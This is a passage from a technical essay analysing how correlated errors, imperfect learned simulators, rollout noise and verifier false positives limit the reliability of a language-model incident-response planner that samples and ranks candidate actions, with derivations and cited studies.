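Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions in parallel and uses the majority output. The argument for its reliability depended on the assumption that the teams would make mistakes independently.

Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why this need not follow. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Even if the teams work entirely independently, the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

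E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Replacing θ with h gives the result for N = 2 above. The versions fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally difficult. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to two different development methods, A and B, for which the last term becomes the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. This covariance can be negative, so if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, a pair with one version from each method can fail together less often than independence predicts.

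In the classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

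*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code. It used the original specification, five of these systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

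Many of the faulty versions contained the same error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different language or agent did not reliably prevent this error. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agents, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

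Redundancy still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. Both experiments are evidence against using the figure that assumes independence as a bound, but not against sampling more than one candidate.

### Do different language models fail on different cases?

Two models with different strengths could each handle incidents that are hard for the other, but the benefit depends on how many hard incidents they share. In the first mix from the table, 10% of incidents are hard, and ten candidates from one model are all bad 6% of the time. The alternative is to draw five candidates from each of two models. If 10% of incidents are also hard for the second model but none of these are hard for the first, the all-bad probability falls to about 5 in 100 million. If half of them are hard for both models, it is still 3%, and if all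 of them are, it stays at 6%.

Measured overlaps between models' errors are large. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, so switching to two stronger models may lower both values of h but leave the overlap high.

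In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from another company, have a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much reliability is lost when programming solutions fail together. They generated solutions to 224 problems with twelve models, five languages and three prompting strategies, then combined groups of solutions by majority vote. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have brought, and groups from a single model achieved less than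 30%. These percentages don't carry over directly to a planner, because a majority vote needs several good solutions, while coverage needs only one. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompting strategy, and that ranking probably does carry over.

Two models with less correlated errors don't necessarily fail together less often, because the less similar model may also be worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that when models judge claims, pairs from different families had less correlated errors but accepted false claims together almost as often as pairs from the same family. Iyengar derives the exact condition under which adding candidates from model B to those from model A raises coverage. B has to do better on the cases that A still fails after N attempts, whatever B's overall accuracy. Formally,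 the average of ln h_B has to be lower than the average of ln h_A when each case is weighted by h_A^N.

Calculating the all-bad probability from correlations between pairs is also risky. Suppose three candidates each fail half the time, and every pair is independent. If all three are independent, they fail together 12.5% of the time. If they are instead linked so that the number of failures is always odd, they all fail 25% of the time, and if the number is always even, they never all fail. Every pairwise statistic is the same in these three cases. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the measured 5.2%.

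### What the remedies can repair

**Different prompts.** A second prompt helps if it lowers h on the hard cases. Suppose one prompt has h = 0.95 on a hard incident and another has h = 0.6. Ten candidates all fail 6% of the time if five come from each prompt, compared with 60% if all ten come from the first. But rewording a question does not supply missing knowledge, and the small effect of prompting in the study by Nogueira and colleagues suggests that such large differences are uncommon.

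Raising the temperature can reduce the all-bad probability even as it increases the average h. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses between one useful and one useless action, with the probabilities of the first mix at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 makes the more likely action even more likely, so h on the hard incidents rises from 0.95 to 0.993. The average h falls from 14% to 11%, but the all-bad probability for ten candidates rises from 6% to 9%. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the average h to 25% and reduces the all-bad probability to 1.3%. A developer who tunes the temperature on single answers may therefore choose a bad setting for N candidates.

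The benefit in this example is optimistic, because real actions consist of many tokens and a high temperature can introduce an error at each one. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that changing the temperature and prompts did not restore the variety missing from a model's outputs.

Retrieval can bring h below 1 by supplying a missing fact. Separate searches for different candidates would reduce the risk that one wrong page misleads them all. The candidates would still share any errors in the incident description, much as the coding agents all shared one specification that was ambiguous in places.

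Estimating a separate h for each type of case lets the planner generate more candidates for hard incidents. In the first mix, 2 candidates for each easy incident and 90 for each hard one average about 11 per incident. The all-bad probability falls to 0.3%, compared with 6% when every incident gets ten. This only works if the planner can recognise the type before it acts, and a new kind of attack may not fit any of the types. Jensen's inequality still applies within each type, so the types have to be narrow. But narrow types have fewer labels each, and splitting 150 labels into five groups of 30 brings the margin back to 0.277 in every group.

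**Reporting the spread of h.** To see the spread at all, someone has to label several candidates from the same incident. If c of n candidates are hallucinated and n is at least N, the chance that N of them picked at random are all hallucinated is

C(c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. This is an unbiased estimate of h^N for that incident, and its average over many incidents is an unbiased estimate of E[h^N]. Raising the observed share c/n to the power N is not. With 19 hallucinated candidates out of 20 and N = 10, the first method gives 50% and the second 60%. Fitting a Beta distribution requires fewer labels per incident, but a smooth curve can miss a group of impossible cases. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of the 175 SWE-bench systems from a small sample of them, the Beta model was off by 3.8 percentage points on average. A model that allowed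 a separate group with h = 1 was off by 2.2.

The precision of any such estimate depends mainly on the number of incidents. If a planner has at least one good candidate in each of 30 test incidents, the 99% upper limit on the all-bad probability is still 14%, no matter how many candidates each incident had. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 459 incidents without an all-bad set, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 4.6 million. When failures are too rare to test for, the bound has to rest on an assumption about how h varies. Butler and Finelli described the same problem for N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

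## Checking that the simulator can tell useful actions from useless ones

Even when at least one candidate is good, the incident planner selects a hallucinated one if its rollouts happen to come out shorter. The first proposition in Hammar and colleagues gives a condition under which this cannot happen. It compares the progress gap δ, the smallest saving from any useful action, with three other quantities:

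- η, the simulator error, compares predicted with true next-state probabilities. For one state and one action, add up the absolute differences over all possible next states. η is the largest such sum for any state and action. It is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one that, in at least one case, predicts only states that cannot occur.
- ‖J‖ is the longest true time-to-go from any state.
- ‖J̃‖ is the longest time-to-go according to the simulator.

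Suppose that at least one candidate is good, that both times are finite, and that M is large enough for the rollout averages to be accurate. The planner then selects a good action if

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1).

### Proving the condition

The proof counts time in actions. From any unfinished state, recovery takes one action plus whatever time remains afterwards. Let F be the matrix of true probabilities of moving from one unfinished state to another when the language model chooses the action, and let F̃ be the simulator's version. Then

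J = 1 + FJ and J̃ = 1 + F̃J̃.

These are Bellman equations, which express the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. The finished state drops out because its time-to-go is zero. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

J̃ − J = F̃(J̃ − J) + (F̃ − F)J.

The last term is the error from a single wrong prediction. For any state, the differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most η, and each one multiplies a time of at most ‖J‖, so this term is at most η‖J‖. The term before it carries the errors of later steps back to the current one. The total error is therefore the sum of the one-step errors along a simulated recovery. Such a recovery lasts at most ‖J̃‖ steps on average, so

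‖J̃ − J‖ ≤ η‖J‖‖J̃‖.

The planner doesn't compare states, though. It compares candidates, using the expected total time Q(s, a) = 1 + E[J(s′)] if recovery begins with action a. The simulator's estimate of this total, Q̃(s, a), can be wrong about the time-to-go after the action, by at most η‖J‖‖J̃‖, and about which state the action leads to, which adds at most η‖J‖. Call the sum Δ:

|Q̃(s, a) − Q(s, a)| ≤ η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1) = Δ.

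A hallucinated action has a true total of at least 1 + J(s), and a useful one has at most 1 + J(s) − δ. In the worst case, the simulator underestimates the hallucinated action's total by Δ and overestimates the useful one's by Δ. If δ is greater than 2Δ, the useful action still has the lower estimated total, which proves the proposition.

The bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the simulator adds to some states it takes away from others, and η counts this shifted probability twice. At most η/2 actually moves, and moving it changes the expected time by at most η‖J‖/2. The condition can therefore be relaxed to

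δ > η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1).

For example, suppose one stage of the recovery is left, each attempt at it succeeds with probability 0.5, and the simulator uses 0.6 instead. Then η = 0.2, J = 2 and J̃ = 1.67, so the simulator's error is 0.33. The original bound on that error is 0.67. The halved bound is 0.33, which equals the error, so no tighter bound is possible without extra assumptions.

### How accurate the simulator has to be

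The table gives the largest tolerable η when δ = 1 and both times-to-go have the same maximum. The last column expresses the halved condition as an accuracy, assuming each action has only one possible outcome. In that case, η is twice the probability of predicting the wrong state.

| Longest time-to-go | Original condition | Halved condition | Accuracy needed for the halved condition |
|---|---|---|---|
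| 6 actions | η < 1/84 (0.012) | η < 1/42 (0.024) | 98.8% |
| 13 actions | η < 1/364 (0.0027) | η < 1/182 (0.0055) | 99.7% |
| 26 actions | η < 1/1,404 (0.0007) | η < 1/702 (0.0014) | 99.9% |

The reference plan for the ransomware incident has length six. Hammar and colleagues measured an average recovery time close to thirteen for their planner, although ‖J‖ refers to the worst state and is probably longer. The tolerance shrinks roughly with the square of the time-to-go because a longer recovery gives the simulator more steps in which to make a mistake, and each mistake can distort the estimate of a longer remaining time.

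Language models can come close to these accuracies in simple settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models as simulators of text environments. It cites a study in which models fine-tuned on recorded interactions predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a text-based household game. If the mistakes were spread evenly over all states and actions, η would be 0.02, which satisfies the halved condition for 6 actions but not for 13.

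But η is the maximum over all actions, so it is 2 even if the simulator is always right about 99% of them and always wrong about the other 1%. The actions include every text the model could write, so the condition fails if the simulator gets a single bizarre one wrong.

The proof doesn't need such a strict definition. Inside a rollout, an error about an action matters only as often as the model chooses that action, so the errors can be averaged over the model's own choices. Only the candidates need an accurate prediction one by one. Write η_roll for the largest error in any state after this averaging, and η_cand for the error about a particular candidate. The error in that candidate's estimate is then at most

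½‖J‖(η_roll × ‖J̃‖ + η_cand).

A bizarre action that the model almost never writes now adds almost nothing to the bound, unless it turns up among the candidates.

### Why a large progress gap does not help

A larger δ would make the condition easier to meet, but the Bellman equation limits how large δ can be. It states that J(s) is 1 plus the expected time-to-go after an action sampled from the model, so a sampled action reduces the time-to-go by exactly 1 on average. If no action is harmful, the hallucinated share h contributes nothing to this average, and every other action contributes at least δ. This gives (1 − h)δ ≤ 1, or

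δ ≤ 1/(1 − h).

With h = 0.1, the gap is at most 1.11. The gap reaches 2 only if the model hallucinates at least half the time in every state, which also makes the recovery longer. If the model hallucinates half the time, a recovery that needs six useful actions takes 12 actions on average. The original condition then requires η below 1/156, which is stricter than the 1/84 required for a model that never hallucinates, even though the gap is twice as large.

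Harmful actions raise the limit on δ because useful actions have to make up for them, but harmful actions also lengthen the recovery. Since no action can save more time than remains, the original condition always requires η to be below 1/(2(‖J̃‖ + 1)), which is 1/14 when ‖J̃‖ is six actions.

In practice, δ may be well below 1. When actions can make partial progress, a useful action may save only a tenth of a step. δ is then at most 0.1, and the tolerance on η is ten times smaller than in the table.

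### Failing the condition does not mean failing to rank

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a recovery has six stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds half the time, but the simulator uses 60%. The true expected total is 12 actions if the planner starts with a useful action and 13 if it starts with a useless one. The simulator's estimates are 10 and 11. Both are two actions too low, but the estimate for the useful action is still one lower than the estimate for the useless one. The original condition fails in this example because it requires δ to exceed 52.8, and δ is 1.

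The ranking stays correct because the simulator makes the same error for both candidates, which cancels when the planner compares them. The proof has to allow for errors in opposite directions. It also assumes that the error in every wrong prediction spans the longest possible remaining time, while here each error spans only one stage.

A weaker guarantee needs no progress gap. RL Theory's *online planning*, a set of lecture notes, proves that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, the action with the best estimate is within 2ε of the best action. For the incident planner, this means that recovery takes at most 2Δ more actions with the selected candidate than with the best one. With η = 0.02 and the halved error bound, 2Δ is 0.84 actions when the longest time-to-go is 6 and 3.64 when it is 13. The planner may still select a hallucinated action, but the guarantee limits the resulting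 delay. Operators may find this guarantee more useful, because it doesn't treat an action that saves a tenth of a step as completely different from one that saves nothing.

The squared time-to-go also appears outside this proof. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh used in their 2002 work on reinforcement learning, states that a policy has similar values in two models with similar transition probabilities, and that the difference in value grows with the planning horizon (the number of steps the planner looks ahead). For planning with an imperfect simulator, RL Theory derives a bound that multiplies the one-step error by the square of the effective horizon.

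This suggests shortening the rollouts. Jiang and others showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead, much as a simpler statistical model can do better when there is little data. An incident planner could stop each rollout after three steps, but it would then need another way to estimate the time left from there, and a poor estimate would replace one source of error with another. A study of web agents that Li and colleagues describe also supports short rollouts. Predictions written as short descriptions of what changed were good enough to score candidate actions at short horizons, but they degraded faster than other formats at longer ones.

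### Estimating δ and η

Hammar and colleagues report no values for δ or η, and the theoretical curve in their evaluation assumes that the condition holds. They give a procedure for estimating δ and η from labelled historical incidents, but it has three problems.

Its estimate of δ is the smallest difference between the *predicted* times-to-go before and after a useful action. But δ concerns true times, and the condition is supposed to check whether the predicted times are accurate, so estimating δ from them is circular. In the preprint, Hammar and colleagues suggest using incidents with known recovery outcomes instead, which avoids this problem.

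Estimating η requires the true probability of each next state, but an incident record contains only the outcome that occurred. Suppose a malware scan succeeds 70% of the time and the simulator predicts exactly that. Comparing the prediction with a single record gives an error of 0.6 if the scan succeeded and 1.4 if it failed, even though the prediction is correct. Estimating the true probabilities requires many repetitions of the same action in the same state, which few incident records contain.

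The procedure also estimates δ as a minimum and η as a maximum over only the actions in the dataset. Actions outside the dataset can only make the true δ smaller and the true η larger, so both estimates are biased towards passing the test. Historical responses probably contain mostly sensible actions, but the planner also needs accurate predictions for useless ones.

Such records can be misleading. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that simply looked up the most similar of 10,000 recorded transitions. It reproduced all eight test rollouts exactly when the actions came from the same source as the records, but it was right only 30% of the time on test cases chosen to cover every rule of the environment.

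Even with ideal tests, confirming a small η takes many predictions. For an action with one possible outcome, η below 1/364 means the simulator predicts wrongly less than once in 728 attempts. Confirming this with 99% confidence takes about 3,350 predictions without a mistake, for one state and one action.

### When actions take different amounts of time

The NDSS version keeps the preprint's condition even though its actions can differ in duration. Repeating the equal-time proof with durations changes it in two places.

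The first change is to replace ‖J̃‖ with K, the largest expected number of simulated actions from any state. The proof uses ‖J̃‖ as the number of steps in a simulated recovery, but this equals the simulated time only if every action takes one unit. The printed condition therefore depends on the unit of measurement. Converting hours to minutes multiplies δ by 60 and ‖J‖ × ‖J̃‖ by 3,600, so the same simulator can meet the condition when time is measured in hours and fail it when time is measured in minutes.

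The other change is that durations no longer cancel when the planner compares two candidates. Let D be the largest difference in duration between any two actions. The halved condition becomes

δ > η‖J‖(K + 1) + D.

The worked example in the NDSS paper shows how demanding this is. Its actions take between 1 minute (containment and assessment) and 120 minutes (preservation), so D is 119 minutes. After containment and assessment, a planner that goes straight to preserving the evidence needs another 150 minutes, 120 for preservation and 30 for the remaining actions. If it runs a useless one-minute command first, it needs 151. Counted in actions, the totals would be 3 and 4. Switching from actions to minutes therefore shrinks the increase caused by the useless command from a third to less than 1%.

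The planner still chooses the useful action here if the simulator is accurate enough. The halved bound, applied to just these two candidates, requires η below 1/755. In less favourable cases, the planner chooses the quick useless action even with a perfect simulator, as in the earlier example with totals of 101 and 110 minutes. It can then choose the useless action again at the next decision.

In their evaluation, Hammar and colleagues gave each action one unit of time, or two if it included unnecessary steps. D is then at most 1, but with δ around 1, even that can eliminate the gap.

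### How many rollouts are needed

The proposition assumes that M is "sufficiently large" but does not specify how large. Even with a perfect simulator, the average of M rollouts varies by chance, so a hallucinated action can be chosen because its rollouts happened to be short.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the rollout lengths, which measures how much they vary. Hoeffding's inequality in its basic form needs a fixed maximum length, which rollouts don't have. A similar inequality holds if very long rollouts are no more common than under a normal distribution with the same σ:

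P(average is off by more than δ/2) ≤ 2 exp(−Mδ²/(8σ²)).

If all N averages are within δ/2 of their expected values, the useful action has the shortest one. The probability that at least one average is further off is at most N times the right side. Setting this equal to a target α and solving for M gives

M ≥ (8σ²/δ²) × ln(2N/α).

For three candidates, σ = 3, δ = 1 and α = 1%, the result is 461 rollouts per candidate, or 1,383 per decision. Hammar and colleagues used 3 per candidate, or 9 per decision. At the speed that Gao and colleagues measured for their related planner, 461 rollouts per candidate would take about ten hours per action on one GPU.

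These values of σ and δ are assumed, and the number of rollouts depends strongly on their ratio. If a recovery needs six useful actions and the model hallucinates half the time, σ is about 3.5 and δ is 2, so the formula gives 154 rollouts.

The formula is also conservative. If the averages follow a normal distribution and there is one useful and one hallucinated candidate, with σ = 3 and a gap of 1 as before, 98 rollouts each reduce the probability of picking the hallucinated action to 1%. With 3 rollouts each, the probability is 34%, which is better than chance but far from the regime that the proposition describes. With 10 each, it is 23%.

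Statisticians and operations researchers call this problem ranking and selection. They study how many times to simulate each of several options in order to find the best one. In a common approach, the user sets the smallest difference worth detecting, and the procedure guarantees the right choice with a chosen probability whenever the best option leads by at least that much. Many procedures work in rounds, dropping candidates that are clearly behind and using the remaining simulations on the close contenders. A planner that did the same could avoid most of its rollouts when one candidate is obviously useless.

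Simulator error and sampling noise compete for the same gap. If simulator error can use up 2Δ of it, only δ − 2Δ is left to absorb the noise. As long as that is above zero, the complete bound for one decision on one incident is

P(selected action is hallucinated) ≤ h^N + 2N exp(−M(δ − 2Δ)²/(8σ²)).

This bound makes precise the claim that planning time can make the probability arbitrarily small. Raising N alone shrinks the left term but enlarges the right one, so M has to rise as well, though only with the logarithm of N. In the example with σ = 3, going from 3 to 15 candidates raises M from 461 to 577. Simulator error has a larger effect, since M has to quadruple if the error takes up half the gap, and the bound no longer guarantees anything if it takes up the whole gap.

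### Errors that more rollouts cannot remove

As M grows, the average approaches the simulator's expected value, not the true one. The difference between the two is bias, and more rollouts do not change it.

Bias in the simulator can even make extra rollouts harmful. Suppose six actions remain. Candidate A is useless, so its true total is 7, and B is useful, with a true total of 6. The simulator is right about B but wrongly gives A a 90% chance of completing two stages at once, so its expected total for A is 5.2. With 3 rollouts each and σ = 3, the planner still picks B 37% of the time, because noise sometimes reverses the order of the two estimates. With 461 rollouts each, it picks A almost every time.

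When a language model checks its own proposals, mistakes like this are more likely than its average accuracy suggests, because the candidates are not a random sample of actions. A model tends to propose an action because its training text makes that action look effective, and the same association can lead it to predict success. In the earlier example of the server mistaken for a Linux machine, the Linux command is both a likely candidate and one whose predicted result is too good. In the bound with separate errors, η_cand can then be close to 2 for the very candidate the planner should reject, even if η_roll is tiny. The estimate for that candidate can be too short by nearly the whole remaining recovery time.

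Such a simulator would violate the condition, but a low average error on historical incidents would not reveal the violation. A more relevant test is to collect hallucinated actions that the model proposed and measure how often the simulator predicts that they will make progress.

Using a different model as the simulator helps if that model doesn't share the mistaken belief. Checking the belief is more direct. A single query to the server would establish which operating system it runs, which no number of rollouts can do.

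### Evidence from planning through learned simulators

Schwoebel and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a simulator. In one, the model predicts each next state directly, as in the incident planner. In the other, the model writes the rules of the environment as a program, which software runs once it passes a set of checks. They tested both with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 in three small environments with known rules: a software project, a shared orchard and a triage queue.

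The programs predicted every step correctly in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while the model's direct predictions included at least one mistake in every rollout. The first mistake came after about 11 steps on average in the orchard, but after 2 or fewer in the other two environments. If each prediction is independently wrong with probability ε, a rollout of t steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^t. Even at 99% accuracy per step, this probability is 94% for 6 steps and 88% for 13. Schwoebel and colleagues also report that planning through the verified program led to better results than planning through the model's direct predictions.

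A program is also much faster. In the software-project environment, it simulated about 15,000 steps per second, while the language model took three seconds per step. Predicting the states in 1,383 six-step rollouts would take about half a second with the program and seven hours with the model. With a program, noise is no longer a serious problem, although a planner like the one for incidents would still need the language model to choose the actions within each rollout.

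A program can pass the checks and still be biased, because they test whether it runs and respects the declared constraints, not whether its rules are correct. With a weaker model as the programmer, every program passed the checks, but none had all the rules right. The perfect results also depended on a written description of the rules. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to infer them from recorded transitions, its program was right in only 43% of the test cases, and larger models did no better. Nobody has a written description of how an unknown attacker will react, but some parts of a recovery follow known rules, such as whether a firewall setting blocks a given address, and a planner could simulate those in code.

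*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that choose a robot's movement by generating a video of what each movement would lead to. The paper's method, CURE, includes a test much like the condition in the incident planner's proof. An action is "contended" if its estimated value is within twice the model's error of the leading action's. As in the proof, the error is doubled because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. CURE uses an average error measured on held-out data, so the test can be computed in practice, but unlike the proof's condition, it doesn't cover the worst case.

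CURE also measures support, or how well the training data cover the actions the planner is comparing. It combines model error and support into a certificate for each decision. On a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks across a table, 22% of decisions passed. Kim and colleagues scored decisions by regret, where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. Certified decisions averaged 0.06 and the others 0.38. Choosing the same share of decisions by a standard measure of video quality gave an average regret of 0.49, higher than that of the decisions left out. A simulation can look convincing and still lead the planner to rank the actions wrongly. The same caution applies to a fluent description of a successful recovery.

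The experiments also separate noise from bias. Going from 1 to 16 rollouts per action reduced regret from 0.17 to 0.12 when 5% of the training clips showed something other than the robot's default movement, but regret stayed above 0.68 when only 0.5% did. Similarly, going from 16 to 128 candidates reduced regret from 0.39 to 0.18 with the 5% data, but regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 with the 0.5% data.

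In the sparse case, new data helped far more than computation. Kim and colleagues cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29 by adding 300 clips of actions that the training data lacked. For an incident planner, the equivalent would be to carry out rarely recorded actions, including useless ones, on a replica network and train the simulator on the results.

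## What more candidates do when the verifier sometimes accepts bad actions

If the simulator meets the condition in the NDSS paper, the planner never ranks a hallucinated candidate above a useful one. Few verifiers have this guarantee. Software tests miss bugs, and language model judges accept convincing mistakes. With such verifiers, h^N alone does not bound the probability of selecting a hallucinated action.

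The first case is a verifier that can only accept or reject. It accepts a good candidate with probability v, the true-positive rate, and a hallucinated one with probability f, the false-positive rate. The planner samples N candidates and picks one at random from those that pass. If none passes, it abstains.

### A limit that does not depend on N

Iyengar derives the exact probability that this rule selects a good candidate for one incident, assuming the candidates are independent. A candidate is good and passes with probability a = (1 − h)v. The probability that a candidate passes, whether good or bad, is s = (1 − h)v + hf.

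Now give each candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The arrival times have nothing to do with quality, so taking the earliest candidate that passes is equivalent to picking at random among all that pass. A candidate that arrives at time u wins if it passes and none of the other N − 1 both arrives earlier and passes. Each of the others does so with probability su. Adding up over all candidates and arrival times gives

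P(selected action is good) = N a ∫₀¹ (1 − su)^(N−1) du = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The last factor is the probability that at least one candidate passes. The fraction a/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling, is the share of good candidates among those that pass, and it does not depend on N. If the candidates come from several models, the same argument works with each model's own a and s inside the integral.

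Replacing a with hf gives the probability of selecting a hallucinated action:

P(selected action is hallucinated) = hf / (hf + (1 − h)v) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The table shows the result for v = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| h | Candidates | Selects a good action | Selects a hallucinated action | Abstains | Hallucinated share of selected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 92% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
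| 0.3 | 10 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.002% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% | 50% |

With extra candidates, the planner abstains less often, but the hallucinated share of the actions it selects stays the same. At h = 0.9, going from 1 candidate to 30 raises the probability of selecting a hallucinated action from 9% to 50%, because a planner with one candidate usually abstains. If the planner has to act, and picks at random when no candidate passes, the probability instead falls from 90% to 50%, which is the limit in both cases.

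The limit is easier to see as odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is hallucinated are h to 1 − h. Passing the check multiplies those odds by f/v. In the example, f/v is 1/9, so odds of 9 to 1 become even.

This makes a very small failure probability much harder to reach than it would be if h^N were the failure probability. With h = 0.377, the upper limit from the sample of 30 labelled actions, fifteen candidates were enough to bring the probability that all of them are bad below one in a million. To keep the hallucinated share of selected actions below one in a million with v = 0.9, f has to be below about 1.5 in a million. Confirming that with 99% confidence would require testing the verifier on about 3.1 million hallucinated actions without one false acceptance.

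*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that samples one candidate at a time and stops at the first that passes, a rule the paper attributes to Dorner and others. The system needs 1/s candidates on average, which is 1.5 at h = 0.3 and 5.6 at h = 0.9. The paper measures how far the result falls short of the best achievable one. If the system is allowed to depart far enough from the model's usual outputs, the expression for this shortfall simplifies to hf/s, the same limit as above.

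They write the shortfall using Youden's index, v − f, a common one-number summary of a test's accuracy. The index alone does not determine the limit. A verifier with v = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has an index of 0.8, as does one with v = 0.8 and f = 0. At h = 0.9, half of the actions the first verifier accepts are hallucinated, compared with none for the second.

### Why a late acceptance is weaker evidence

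The hallucinated share of selected actions is constant in N for a single incident, but it rises with N across a mix of incidents. Take the earlier mix, in which 90% of incidents have h = 0.05 and 10% have h = 0.95, again with v = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If the first candidate passes, it is hallucinated 1.8% of the time. If the first four fail and the fifth passes, the fifth is hallucinated 65% of the time, because an incident with four straight rejections is probably one of the hard ones, with h = 0.95. Overall, the hallucinated share grows from 1.8% with one candidate to 5.9% with ten, and approaches 7.3% as N increases further.

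*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in maths solutions sampled from a model as training data. Human experts rechecked a sample of the solutions that the verifier had accepted. They rejected 28% when the model had needed two attempts to get a solution accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models repeated the check and found the same trend but far fewer errors. One rejected 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% of the solutions in these groups. A developer who estimates f with a judge model may therefore get a value several times too low.

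Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted action would do. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and its test suite as the verifier. A solution that passed this suite but failed the much larger HumanEval+ suite counted as a false positive. A correct solution earned 1 point, a false positive lost a set number of points, and finding no passing solution scored 0. With a 4-point penalty for false positives, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation.

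They also fitted a simple model to the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values determine the chance that the search ends at each attempt, and whether it is likely to end with a correct solution or a wrong one.

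| Attempt | Search ends with a correct solution | Search ends with a false positive | Highest cost at which the attempt pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 points |

If a false positive loses ten times as many points as a correct solution gains, even the first attempt loses about half a point on average, so the best number of samples is zero. Stroebl and colleagues obtained zero for almost all the models they fitted. This result comes from the fit, since their direct resampling runs only covered penalties of up to 8 points. They also found that false positives increased much more slowly with the number of attempts for some model families, including Code Llama, which makes more attempts worthwhile when the penalty is small.

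If the loss from a hallucinated action is ten times the gain from a good one, a planner gains on average from acting on an accepted candidate only if fewer than 1 in 11 accepted candidates (9.1%) are hallucinated. In the earlier example with v = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the hallucinated share is below this threshold at h = 0.3 but not at h = 0.9.

A better generating model lowers h but can raise f. Stroebl and colleagues found that solutions that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, no amount of resampling would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Iyengar, using some of the same data, found that wrong solutions were more likely to pass when they came from stronger models. The false-positive rate of the HumanEval tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

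The two findings are compatible because they concern different fractions. Suppose every good solution passes. With a weak model that has h = 0.9 and f = 0.02, 15% of accepted solutions are wrong. With a strong model that has h = 0.1 and f = 0.3, only 3% are. But keeping the old value of f after upgrading the generating model makes the calculated limit too low. With f = 0.02, the strong model's accepted solutions would appear to be wrong only 0.2% of the time.

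### Selecting the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the planner takes the candidate with the highest one. The incident planner does this with the estimated recovery time, where shorter is better. A good candidate wins if all the others score lower. With N candidates, Iyengar's formula for this is

P(selected action is good) = N(1 − h) × E[H(Y)^(N−1)],

where Y is the score of a good candidate and H(Y) is the probability that a random candidate scores lower.

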